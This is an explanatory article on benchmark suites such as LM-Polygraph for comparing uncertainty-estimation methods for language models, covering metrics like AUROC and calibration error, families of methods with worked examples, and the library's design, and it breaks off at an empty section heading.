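# Large benchmark suites for comparing uncertainty methods for language models

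## What a benchmark of uncertainty methods compares

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths. An uncertainty method gives each output a number that is higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Some methods instead produce a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher when the output is more likely to be right. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and a benchmark suite is the code, data and metrics for running many of them under the same conditions and ranking them. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced one such suite along with a Python package of the same name. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) extended it to eleven tasks.

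### Answering or abstaining

Most of these tests are motivated by selective answering, in which a system answers when its uncertainty is low and otherwise abstains, asks a person or passes the question to a stronger model. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, took the idea from selective classification, which dates back at least to 1970 and lets a classifier decline to classify. They name medical and legal questions as cases where selective answering could help.

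A system that abstains when confidence is low can also reject right answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives figures for a system that accepts or rejects answers by their score. When the system accepted everything, 81% of its answers were right. When it accepted only answers that a trained scoring component placed above 0.5, 95% of the accepted answers were right, but it also rejected 24% of the right answers. The F1-score, a common metric that combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, was higher for accepting everything (0.89 against 0.84). A metric read at a single threshold can therefore hide how useful a score is, and suites mostly rely on metrics that cover all thresholds.

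### One question through the pipeline

Nearly all the suites follow the same steps, which *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes as a five-stage workflow. One of the paper's examples uses the question "On September 28th, NASA announced that what had been detected on Mars?" from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The suite puts the question into a prompt template and sends it to GPT-3.5, which replies "Possible signs of life".

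Next, each uncertainty method scores that reply. Huang and colleagues show two methods. The first uses the sequence probability, which is the probability the model gave to the whole output, and treats an improbable output as uncertain. The second, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning. The first method gave the Mars answer a higher uncertainty than roughly 93% of the model's answers, and the second gave it a higher uncertainty than roughly 81%.

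A correctness function, which may be a rule or another model, then scores the answer by comparing it with the reference, in this case "flowing water". Huang and colleagues used a word-overlap measure for much of their work, which gives this answer zero because it shares no word with the reference. Other suites use a language model for this step. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.1 the question, the reference and the answer, and had it label the answer correct or incorrect.

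A method can do well on a single question by chance, so the metric is computed over the whole dataset. The second question asks which singer had hits with two named songs, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers Roberta Flack. The sequence-probability method placed this answer among the least uncertain 5%, while semantic entropy placed it at about the 86th percentile of uncertainty, above the wrong answer about Mars. The wrong answer should rank as more uncertain than the right one, so only the sequence-probability method ordered this pair correctly. AUROC, the most common metric, is the share of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in the dataset that a method orders correctly, so 0.5 is no better than chance. LM-Polygraph uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much quality rises as the system discards its most uncertain outputs. Huang and colleagues picked these two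 questions to make a point, and the two methods were much closer over the full set than the pair suggests. They scored 0.037 and 0.051 on the error measure that Huang and colleagues propose, where lower is better.

The last step is to average over datasets and models, which can hide how much the ranking of methods varies among them. Wang and Zhang tested 11 methods that compare several sampled answers, using three datasets of open-ended questions and four models. The method with the highest average AUROC came seventh on TriviaQA with DeepSeek-V3.2, while the method with the lowest average came first.

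For a fair comparison, the methods should all score the same answers. LM-Polygraph computes the shared inputs, such as the main answer, its token probabilities and the extra samples, once per question, and each method then turns them into a score, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes. This doesn't work for methods that ask the model to state its own confidence, because changing the prompt can change the answer. In Wang and Zhang's tests of such methods, one small model's accuracy on TriviaQA ranged from 48% to 53% depending on the method. Part of the difference between two methods' results then comes from the different answers they score.

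### What the score needs and what it describes

Methods differ first in the access they require. White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or internal states, while black-box methods need only its text, which is often all that a commercial provider offers. Some providers also return token probabilities, an intermediate case that Huang and colleagues call "grey-box" access.

Lin and colleagues illustrate a black-box method, which needs no access to the language model's internals, with the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Three sampled responses are "Olympia", a full sentence naming Olympia in Greece, and "Corinth". A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails or contradicts another, puts the first two in one group and the third in another. Getting two groups from three samples suggests some uncertainty. Methods like this,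 called sample-diversity methods, measure how much several answers to one prompt differ.

The same example shows why uncertainty and confidence are not simply opposites. In the stricter usage of Lin and colleagues, uncertainty, U(x), is the spread of the answers the model might give to an input x, while confidence, C(x, y), applies to one particular answer y. The spread over Olympia and Corinth is the same whichever answer the system shows the user, but "Olympia" deserves more confidence because two of the three samples support it. Ambiguity in the question can also cause spread. Lin and colleagues give the example of the Philadelphia Eagles' latest Super Bowl win (as of 2023), which could be dated to 2017 or 2018 because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

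In their experiments, confidence predicted whether a response was correct more reliably than uncertainty did. Benchmark suites mostly ignore this distinction so that they can compare all methods in one table. Wang and Zhang, for example, convert all uncertainty scores into confidence scores before testing them. This is convenient, but it means that methods designed to measure uncertainty about a question are scored on how well they judge a single answer.

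Scores also differ in how much text they cover. For a short answer, one score for the whole output is enough. A biography of several paragraphs may be mostly right but wrong about a birthplace, and a single score will not help the reader find the error. Claim-level scoring gives each factual statement its own score. Vashurin and colleagues extracted 2,499 claims from English biographies written by the model Mistral 7B, and their automatic checker marked about a fifth of them as unsupported. Many methods do not carry over to scoring individual claims. Sample-diversity methods, for example, are hard to apply because a second sampled biography may not contain the claim at all.

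### Ranking and calibration

A raw uncertainty score is often not a probability. In the introductory code example in *LM-Polygraph*, a small open model, BLOOMz-3B, answers the question "Who is George Bush?" with "President of the United States", and the answer receives an uncertainty score of −6.86. A user cannot interpret this score on its own, but a system can compare it with the scores of other outputs, then accept the outputs with the lowest scores and reject those with the highest. AUROC and PRR both measure how well a method ranks outputs in this way, which is also called discrimination.

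Calibration, a different property, is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of right answers. About 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

A score can rank answers well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a method might give five right answers a confidence of 0.95 and five wrong answers 0.85. The ranking is perfect, and a system with its threshold at 0.9 would accept all the right answers and no others. But none of the answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right, and the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, is 0.45. If the method instead gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.5, the calibration would be perfect because half of them are right, but all the answers would have the same score. *Improving Semantic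 Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two-answer versions of both cases to argue for testing both properties together. Huang and colleagues prove a more general result using their own ranking error, which is based on whether average correctness falls as uncertainty rises. For any two values above 0 and up to one half, there is a confidence score with the first as its ranking error and the second as its ECE.

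Real methods come close to these extremes. The table gives three results from Wang and Zhang, with AUROC and ECE on a scale of 0 to 100. HotpotQA questions require several reasoning steps, and CoQA questions are asked during a conversation.

| Model and dataset | How the method gets its confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Maps the model's hedging phrases to numbers, over five samples | 27.4% | 84.6 | 36.7 |
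| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Asks for candidate answers with probabilities that sum to 1, over five samples | 24.4% | 84.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | Asks once for reasoning, an answer and a confidence | 95.6% | 68.2 | 1.0 |

The first two methods have nearly the same AUROC, but the second has a much lower ECE. The third row's calibration looks excellent, but a model that is right 95.6% of the time can achieve this by assigning about 95% confidence to nearly every answer. That does little to identify the few wrong answers.

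Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that ranking is less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the confidence numbers themselves mean anything. This seems right to me for a number shown to a user, but too strong for selective answering.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average of the results it reviews. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of its valid answers. That loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

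Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. With some labelled examples, one can rescale a score to match how often the answers are correct. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order, so such rescaling cannot improve a poor ranking. This is a good reason for suites to put ranking first, provided that readers don't take a high place in the table to mean that a method's scores can be read as probabilities.

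### Why researchers built shared suites

Before shared suites, researchers set up the pipeline differently in each paper. Vashurin and colleagues describe the field as fragmented, with many studies that nobody could compare. Researchers used quite arbitrary thresholds to turn graded quality scores into "right" and "wrong". Many papers left out plain sequence probability, which is hard to beat on short outputs, and compared their new method with entropy-based scores that often do worse. Many also measured quality by word overlap, which can miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of an answer.

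Changing only the threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which method ranks best. Huang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's answers on TriviaQA by word overlap and varied this threshold. The sequence-probability method looked worse than the others when the threshold was below 0.2, but was the best when it was above 0.8. Two papers could therefore run the same methods on the same answers and report opposite results, even if neither contained a mistake.

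The size of the test dataset also matters. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the trained scoring component clearly beat a language model acting as judge on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with 10,541 test answers (AUROC 0.88 against 0.72). On TruthfulQA, with 164 answers, the judge had the higher estimate, but the error margins were about eight times wider, and the paper calls the dataset too small to rank the methods. A new method's lead could be due to chance if it was tested only on a dataset that small.

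A shared suite makes one set of choices for everybody. This makes results comparable, but they then depend on those choices, which may be at least as arbitrary as the ones they replaced. Publishing a suite also doesn't mean that the field will adopt it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) found no widely accepted benchmark a year after LM-Polygraph's first release, and warned that benchmarks can reduce research to beating earlier work on some metric. A few months later, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) still saw a gap in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* and offered their own benchmark, with seven methods and three datasets.

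### Suites, toolkits and rankings of models

People in this field use the word "benchmark" loosely, for both method-ranking suites and toolkits. A suite that ranks methods holds the models and datasets fixed and varies the uncertainty method. A toolkit is a software library that implements the methods, so a developer can attach an uncertainty score to a model's answers without ranking anything. LM-Polygraph is both, but researchers can use either part alone. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* takes its scores from LM-Polygraph and does the evaluation in separate code.

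The third product is a ranking of language models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared nine models or model series on five tasks and found that a more accurate model may be less certain of its answers. Their table can help someone choose a model, but not an uncertainty method to run on it. *UBench* (2024) likewise assesses 20 models, on 11,978 multiple-choice questions, though it also makes a limited comparison between its own way of eliciting confidence and other uncertainty methods.

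## The uncertainty methods under test

Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark covers 29 methods, counting close variants as one, and Wang and Zhang compare 24 black-box methods. Nearly all of these use one or more of four kinds of evidence: the probabilities of the words in the answer, the variation among several answers to the same prompt, the distance between an input and a set of training examples, and the model's own assessment of its answer.

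### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The product of the token probabilities in an output y, given the input x, is the sequence probability P(y | x). The simplest score, MSP (for "maximum sequence probability"), is 1 − P(y | x). It requires almost no computation beyond generating the answer, but longer answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.005 for fifty.

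Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probability over the L tokens: exp(−(1/L) log P(y | x)). Both outputs then score 1.11. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a fifty-token sentence contains a year with a probability of 0.1, while the other 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.06, so it ranks as more certain than the sentence in which every token had a probability of 0.9, despite the uncertain year.

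Mean token entropy takes into account the tokens that the model could have written instead, which MSP and perplexity ignore. It computes −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary at each step, then averages over the output. The entropy at a step is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. But probability also spreads out when the model has several correct synonyms to choose from.

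Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) tries to remove this harmless kind of uncertainty. For each token, it swaps the language model's most likely alternatives into the text one at a time and uses an NLI model to compare each new version with the original. Suppose the claim is "Einstein was born in Ulm", and the probabilities for the last word are 0.5 for "Ulm", 0.3 for "1879" and 0.2 for "Munich". CCP leaves out the version with "1879" because it gives a date instead of a place, so it neither supports nor contradicts the original. The token's score is the probability of the versions that agree divided by the probability of those that agree or contradict, which here is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. CCP multiplies these scores over all tokens and subtracts the product from one. It was designed for single claims but also works on whole outputs. It depends on the NLI model's classification of small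 edits, and it only considers alternatives to one token at a time.

The benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues includes several less common related methods. TokenSAR weights each token's negative log probability by how much deleting the token changes the meaning. Pointwise mutual information compares the probability of the output with and without the prompt, which requires a second pass through the model. Rényi divergence and Fisher-Rao distance measure how far each token distribution is from a uniform one. As printed in the paper's appendix, both formulas give higher values when the model is more certain, so one would have to flip their signs to use them as uncertainty scores.

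All these methods need token probabilities. A model that has learned a falsehood may give it a high probability, and none of these methods can reveal the error by reweighting the tokens.

### Disagreement between samples

Monte Carlo sequence entropy is the sample-diversity method closest to the token methods. It draws K answers at random and averages their negative log probability, −(1/K) Σ log P(yₖ | x). It treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so a model that varies only its wording looks uncertain.

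Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same. Vashurin and colleagues compute it as −Σ (nₘ/K) log Pₘ, where nₘ is the number of samples in group m and Pₘ is the total probability of the answers in it. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") raises each answer's probability according to the probabilities of the other samples and their similarity to it, without sorting answers into hard groups. An answer with many near-equivalents then counts as likely even if its exact wording is rare. SAR combines this adjustment with the token weights of TokenSAR.

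Semantic entropy and SAR in this form still need token probabilities. The black-box methods of Lin and colleagues instead start from S, a K × K table of similarities between the answers. One option is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It is fast to compute, but it too can miss a "not". For example, "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is not the capital" have a similarity of 0.8. The other option is an NLI model, which can be much smaller than the model under test because it only has to compare two texts and needs no knowledge of the answer. The similarity is then either the probability that one answer entails the other or one minus the probability that it contradicts the other. If two answers are unrelated, so that neither supports or contradicts the other, the first similarity is near 0 and the second near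 1.

Each method then summarises the table differently. For example, four samples might read Paris, Paris, Paris and Lyon, with a similarity of 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise.

- The most-frequent-answer score, which LM-Polygraph calls LabelProb, is one minus the share of the commonest answer: 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.
- The number of semantic sets (NumSet) counts the different meanings, here 2.
- The degree matrix score (Deg) adds up each answer's similarities to all answers, including itself. Each Paris has a total, or degree, of 3 and Lyon has 1, which makes 10 out of a possible 16. The score is 1 − 10/16 = 0.375.
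- Semantic entropy can use the shares of the samples as probabilities if the model's own are unavailable: −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).
- Lexical similarity averages the word overlap of all pairs. Three of the six pairs match, so the average is 0.5, and one minus that is also 0.5.

The eigenvalue score, EigV, treats the answers as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links. It computes a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L are numbers that summarise its structure, and by a theorem from graph theory, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the network. The Paris–Lyon network has two pieces, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. EigV adds up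 max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.

When all similarities are 0 or 1, EigV therefore equals the number of semantic sets. It is more useful when answers partly agree, as "Olympia" and "Greece" would in the Zeus example of Lin and colleagues. If their similarity were 0.5, EigV would be 1.33, while NumSet could only be 1 or 2. *Position* (2026), which argues that uncertainty methods for language models amount to unsupervised clustering, describes EigV as an effective number of meanings.

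Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues to give each answer a position in space, with similar answers close together. The score measures how far the answers lie from their centre. In LM-Polygraph's formula, the Paris–Lyon example scores 1.00 if we use the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

The scores react differently when the samples change:

| Score | Paris ×3, Lyon ×1 | Paris ×2, Lyon ×2 | Four different cities |
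|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Semantic sets | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| EigV | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deg | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy (from shares) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| One minus lexical similarity | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Eccentricity (LM-Polygraph's formula) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

An even split is surely more worrying than one dissenting answer, but in this simple case NumSet, EigV and eccentricity each give the same score to both. NumSet and EigV also give only one number for the whole question. The degrees used to compute Deg can give each answer its own confidence, here 3/4 for Paris and 1/4 for Lyon.

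Researchers have since added many variants. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Kernel Language Entropy models heat spreading through the network of answers and computes an entropy from the result. SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the other samples contradict each sentence of the main answer, so the score applies to the text the user sees. SPUQ rewords the question before drawing further answers, to test whether the model's answer depends on small changes in the prompt.

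Generating the extra answers takes most of the added compute in all these methods. The NLI comparisons add to this. Five samples form ten pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes 20 calls to the NLI model. Ten samples take 90 calls.

The most serious failure occurs when the model repeats the same wrong answer. If all four samples read Lyon when the right answer is Paris, there is one semantic set, and Deg and semantic entropy are both zero. Samples can also differ because the question is ambiguous, as with the Super Bowl date. Wang and Zhang add that the comparison model may rate two answers as similar even though they differ in a crucial detail.

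### Distance from training examples

Density methods measure how closely an input resembles the examples used to fit them. They use the model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers h(x). The Mahalanobis distance is (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ), where μ is the average representation of the training examples and Σ describes how they vary. A given deviation from μ counts for more in directions where the examples vary little.

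These examples can come from outside the language model's training data. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 instances from each dataset's training split. After this preparation, scoring a new output takes little compute because it requires no extra generation. But the method needs access to the model's internal states, and someone has to collect suitable examples for every new task.

Density methods are also a poor match for the benchmark because they are good at spotting unfamiliar kinds of input, while the benchmark tests whether they can spot wrong answers. A trivia question about an obscure singer may look much like other trivia questions, and the model may still get it wrong. Two variants adjust the density estimate but still do not measure whether the answer is true. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a large general collection of text, so that generally odd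 inputs do not automatically count as uncertain. Robust density estimation first compresses the representation, then makes the estimate of Σ less sensitive to outliers.

Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ) combines a density score with a score based on token probabilities. It uses the outputs' ranks on the two scores, so it doesn't have to put a distance and a probability on the same scale. HUQ-MD, the version in LM-Polygraph, uses the Mahalanobis distance as the density score. It can catch some errors on familiar inputs that the distance alone would miss, but it needs both the token probabilities and the examples used to compute the distance.

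### The model's own verdict

The last family, which LM-Polygraph calls reflexive methods, prompts the model to evaluate its own answer. In P(True), the prompt includes the answer and a question about whether it is true. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the token "True". The standard version takes one extra call and needs token probabilities. A black-box version repeats the question and counts how often the model replies "True".

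With verbalized confidence, the model states its confidence as a number in the text, such as 0.8. It can give the number together with the answer ("1S", for one step) or in a second turn ("2S"). Some prompts ask for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and others ask the model to reason first. Wang and Zhang also test a stricter form in which the confidences of all candidates must sum to one and, for open questions, the candidates include "None of the above". In a linguistic version, the model uses phrases such as "I am not very sure", which are converted to numbers with a fixed table.

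The appeal is that a single call to any chat model returns a number that already looks like a probability. But Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a style of speaking the model learned in training more than any knowledge of its own errors. It can also shift with the wording of the prompt. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, raise another problem with P(True), which is that the judgement is itself an uncertain output of the same model, so its errors come on top of those in the answer. Self-assessment also seems to require a capable model. Vashurin and colleagues cite earlier work in which P(True) beat MSP on a variety of tasks, but for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

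Hybrid methods combine a model's self-reported confidence with the agreement between its samples. BSDetector gives the agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's rating of its own answer a weight of 0.3, scoring the rating as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". DiNCo corrects for a model's tendency to be confident about everything. If a model gives Paris a confidence of 0.9 but would also give Lyon 0.6, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 and gets 0.6 (assuming the two answers are mutually exclusive). It then averages this value with the agreement between samples. Such combinations can make up for the weakness of a single signal, but someone has to choose the weights, and weights that suit one task may not suit another.

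Wang and Zhang also cover methods that compare several chains of reasoning and methods that have several copies of a model debate an answer. The debates are among the methods that use the most computation in their review. They help only if the copies present different evidence, because copies with the same bias can lead each other to the same mistake.

### Choices inside a method

Suites have to choose details that a method's name doesn't specify, such as the number of samples, the temperature, the similarity model and sometimes the formula itself, and each choice can change the scores.

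Wang and Zhang draw five samples. The entropy of the shares can then take only seven values, because five answers can form seven combinations of group sizes. Hundreds of questions will have tied scores, so the method can't rank them against each other. With ten samples there are up to 42 values. A threshold set in one suite also doesn't carry over to another, because the number of samples changes the scale. The maximum of Deg is 0.8 with five samples and 0.9 with ten.

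Temperature controls how varied random sampling is. Suppose the model gives the one-token answer Paris a probability of 0.75 and Lyon 0.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that all four samples are Paris rises from 32% to 66%, and in those cases every sample-diversity score reaches its minimum. Four samples give a noisy measure even at temperature 1, since nearly a third of runs would show no disagreement. Wang and Zhang use a temperature of 1.0 for the samples and 0.1 for the main answer, while Vashurin and colleagues leave the detailed generation settings to their published code.

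The NLI model matters because it determines which answers count as the same. Lin and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, as do Vashurin and colleagues, whereas Wang and Zhang use a newer DeBERTa model trained on several additional datasets. The rule for merging answers also differs. Lin and colleagues merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. Wang and Zhang's semantic entropy requires entailment to be the most probable of the three labels. If the NLI model gives 0.15 to entailment, 0.80 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction in both directions, only the first rule merges the answers. Under either rule, the model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so the number of groups can depend on the order of the comparisons.

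Any method that uses sequence probabilities can be run with or without length normalisation. LM-Polygraph lists plain and normalised Monte Carlo entropy as separate methods. Two versions of semantic entropy can also give different values because they take their probabilities from different sources. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.05, and four samples contain three Paris and one Lyon. Vashurin and colleagues' white-box formula, with each distinct answer counted once, gives 0.83 nats. Wang and Zhang's version uses only the shares of the samples and gives 0.56 nats.

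Benchmarks also define eccentricity differently. LM-Polygraph takes the square root of the sum of all squared distances from the centre, while Wang and Zhang take the average distance. For the answers Paris, Paris, Paris and Lyon, the results are 1.00 and 0.43. The two versions differ by more than scale, because Wang and Zhang's rises to 0.50 for an even split while LM-Polygraph's stays at 1.00. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark for automatic grading, uses the name for a score based on the longest of the shortest paths between answers in the network. No path connects Paris and Lyon in the example, so this score needs an extra rule. The grading benchmark's eigenvalue score uses only the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is zero for any network with separate pieces. It would therefore not distinguish a set with one differing answer from a set of four different answers.

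Some differences are harmless. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes a variant of Deg that leaves out each answer's similarity to itself. Averaged over the Paris–Lyon samples, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.375. If each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and every question has the same number of samples, this average is Deg multiplied by a constant, so the ranking stays the same.

A suite may also simplify a method to make it fit. Wang and Zhang obtain DiNCo's candidate answers with a more direct prompt than the original procedure uses, and ignore "None of the above" when they pick the answer to score. These decisions are reasonable, but a low rank may reflect the adaptation more than the original idea.

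### Three ways to classify the methods

Vashurin and colleagues divide methods first into white-box and black-box, and then by the kind of evidence they use. They also record whether a method needs training data and whether it can score single claims. Wang and Zhang's June 2026 review covers only black-box methods and divides them into five groups by their main source of information: verbalization, sampling, explanation, multi-agent and hybrid. Many methods outside the sampling group also draw several samples.

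Ou and colleagues, in a review also from June 2026, start with the possible sources of uncertainty, which are the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the random choice of tokens (decoding). They sort the methods into four types. Bayesian methods treat the parameters as uncertain and average over plausible values, ensembles average over several models, consensus-based methods compare several outputs, and single-pass methods can score one output alone.

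The three schemes often disagree about the same method:

| Method | Vashurin and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sample diversity; white-box, with a separate black-box version; high cost | Consensus-based; white-box; medium cost | Sampling-based; black-box; medium cost |
| Deg | Sample diversity; black-box; high cost | Consensus-based; black-box; medium cost | Sampling-based; black-box; medium cost |
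| CCP | Information-based; white-box; low cost | Single-pass; white-box; medium cost | Not covered |
| HUQ | Density-based; white-box; low cost | Single-pass; white-box; high cost | Not covered |
| P(True) | Reflexive; white-box, with a separate black-box version; medium cost | Single-pass; white-box; low cost | Not covered |
| Verbalized confidence | Reflexive; black-box; low or medium cost | Single-pass; black-box; low cost | Verbalization-based; black-box; low or medium cost |

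Most of the disagreement about compute requirements comes from different scales. Ou and colleagues reserve "high" for training a model or keeping several of them, so repeated sampling is "medium" at most. LM-Polygraph lists no such methods, and repeated sampling is at the top of its scale. Some labels are puzzling even within one scheme. Ou and colleagues rate Deg "low" with Jaccard similarity and "medium" with an NLI model, though both versions need the same repeated samples and so should be "medium" by the paper's own definition. Vashurin and colleagues rate LabelProb "low", although its formula also needs K samples. The number of extra generations and NLI calls is a safer guide than any of these labels.

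LM-Polygraph's scheme is the most practical for choosing a method because it starts with what the user can access. Ou and colleagues' scheme is broader and makes it easier to see what the benchmarks leave out. Their survey table has 22 rows of Bayesian methods and ensembles, but neither type is among the 16 methods in their tests on direct answers or in LM-Polygraph's list. Vashurin and colleagues note that ensembles are a very strong baseline for classification but require repeated inference and several stored sets of model weights.

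## How LM-Polygraph is built and how it has grown

LM-Polygraph began in 2023 as a Python library with a small benchmark. It has since grown from 19 uncertainty methods to 38, and its developers have replaced the benchmark with a larger one. They work at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and several other institutions. They publish the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

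### Wrappers, calculators and estimators

LM-Polygraph's *Library design* documentation page divides the software into three layers. A model wrapper lets the rest of the code use the same commands for any language model. Calculators do the computationally heavy work, such as generating answers and using an NLI model to compare them. Estimators, the library's name for uncertainty methods, turn the calculators' results into scores.

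The wrapper determines which methods can run:

- The standard white-box wrapper runs an open model on the user's own hardware and gives access to token probabilities and internal states.
- A second wrapper uses vLLM, a program that generates text faster. It doesn't expose the model's internal states, which rules out methods based on attention (the weights the model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one).
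- A third wrapper handles models that take images as well as text.
- The wrapper for commercial services such as ChatGPT returns text and, if the provider allows it, token probabilities. With text alone, only sample-diversity methods and verbalized confidence work.

Most of the shared quantities come from a few calculators, which LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.stat_calculators package* lists:

| Calculator | What it produces | Methods that use it |
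|---|---|---|
| Main answer | Text, tokens and token probabilities | MSP, perplexity |
| Entropy | Entropy at each token | Mean token entropy |
| Answer without the prompt | Probability of the same text without the question | Pointwise mutual information |
| Sampling | Ten more answers by default | All sample-diversity methods |
| Semantic matrix | NLI comparisons between the samples | Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV |
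| NLI on alternatives | Comparisons of the text with versions that contain another token | CCP |
| Prompt | Probability of a chosen word, such as "True", after a second prompt | P(True) |

According to LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*, the main-answer calculator uses one generation to save the answer, the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, and the ten most probable tokens there. It can also return attention weights and internal representations. The code requires the model to write at least two tokens, stops it after 100 by default, and prevents line breaks unless the user allows them. These conditions are the same for every method in a run, but they can change how often the model is right.

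### One benchmark run

The runner is the part of the code that connects the layers. The example in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.manager* runs a small BLOOMz model on TriviaQA with two methods, MSP and semantic entropy. It also uses two quality metrics to compare answers with references: ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and BARTScore, which uses another language model. The run goes as follows:

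1. Each method and each quality metric comes with a list of the quantities it needs. The runner merges the lists and puts the calculators in order, so that the samples exist before the NLI model compares them.
2. The runner takes four questions at a time and runs each calculator on them once. All the results go into one shared store.
3. MSP reads the probability of the main answer from the store, and semantic entropy reads the samples and their comparisons.
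4. The two quality metrics compare the main answers with the references.
5. After the last question, the runner tests each method against each quality metric, which gives four results.

Adding Deg to this run would not require the language model to generate more text, because the samples and comparisons are already in the store. Sharing samples saves a lot of computation in a large benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues list twelve methods that need samples. At ten samples per question, 2,000 questions require 20,000 samples if the methods share them and 240,000 if each method draws its own.

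Sharing samples also makes the comparison between Deg and EigV fairer, because both methods use the same answers. In the earlier example with Paris at 75% and Lyon at 25%, all four samples were Paris in about a third of runs. If Deg and EigV used separate samples, one set might include Lyon and the other might not, and this chance difference would look like a difference between the methods. Chance still affects how they compare with MSP, which uses no samples, so one run with one set of samples can't show how stable that comparison is.

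The runner also shares samples between white-box and black-box methods. If a run includes both versions of semantic entropy, the runner copies the texts it has already generated instead of generating new ones. Verbalized confidence is again the exception, because Vashurin and colleagues gave these methods their own prompts, taken from earlier work, so those methods scored different answers from the other black-box methods.

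How the runner handles errors can also affect a results table. By default, if a method fails on one batch of questions, the runner removes it from the whole run, including its scores for earlier batches, although the code is documented as skipping the batch. A single out-of-memory error on a graphics card could therefore remove a method from the results. The runner replaces undefined scores with −10,000,000, so an answer that a method could not score counts as one of the most certain. The runner logs both events, but a reader who sees only the final table would miss them.

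Users normally start a run with the command `polygraph_eval` and a configuration file that names the model, data and methods. According to LM-Polygraph's *Basic usage*, the ready-made configuration files come with the code repository but not with the package that Python's installer downloads. Anyone reproducing the benchmark should therefore start from the repository.

The runner saves the text of every answer with its uncertainty and quality scores, so anyone with the files can try a new ranking metric without running the language model again. They can't try a new sample-diversity method unless the run also saved the samples, which it doesn't do by default. Some groups share these files. For example, stat-ml offers saved runs for download with *Uncertainty-LINE*, its code for a method that corrects uncertainty scores for output length.

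### Adding a method

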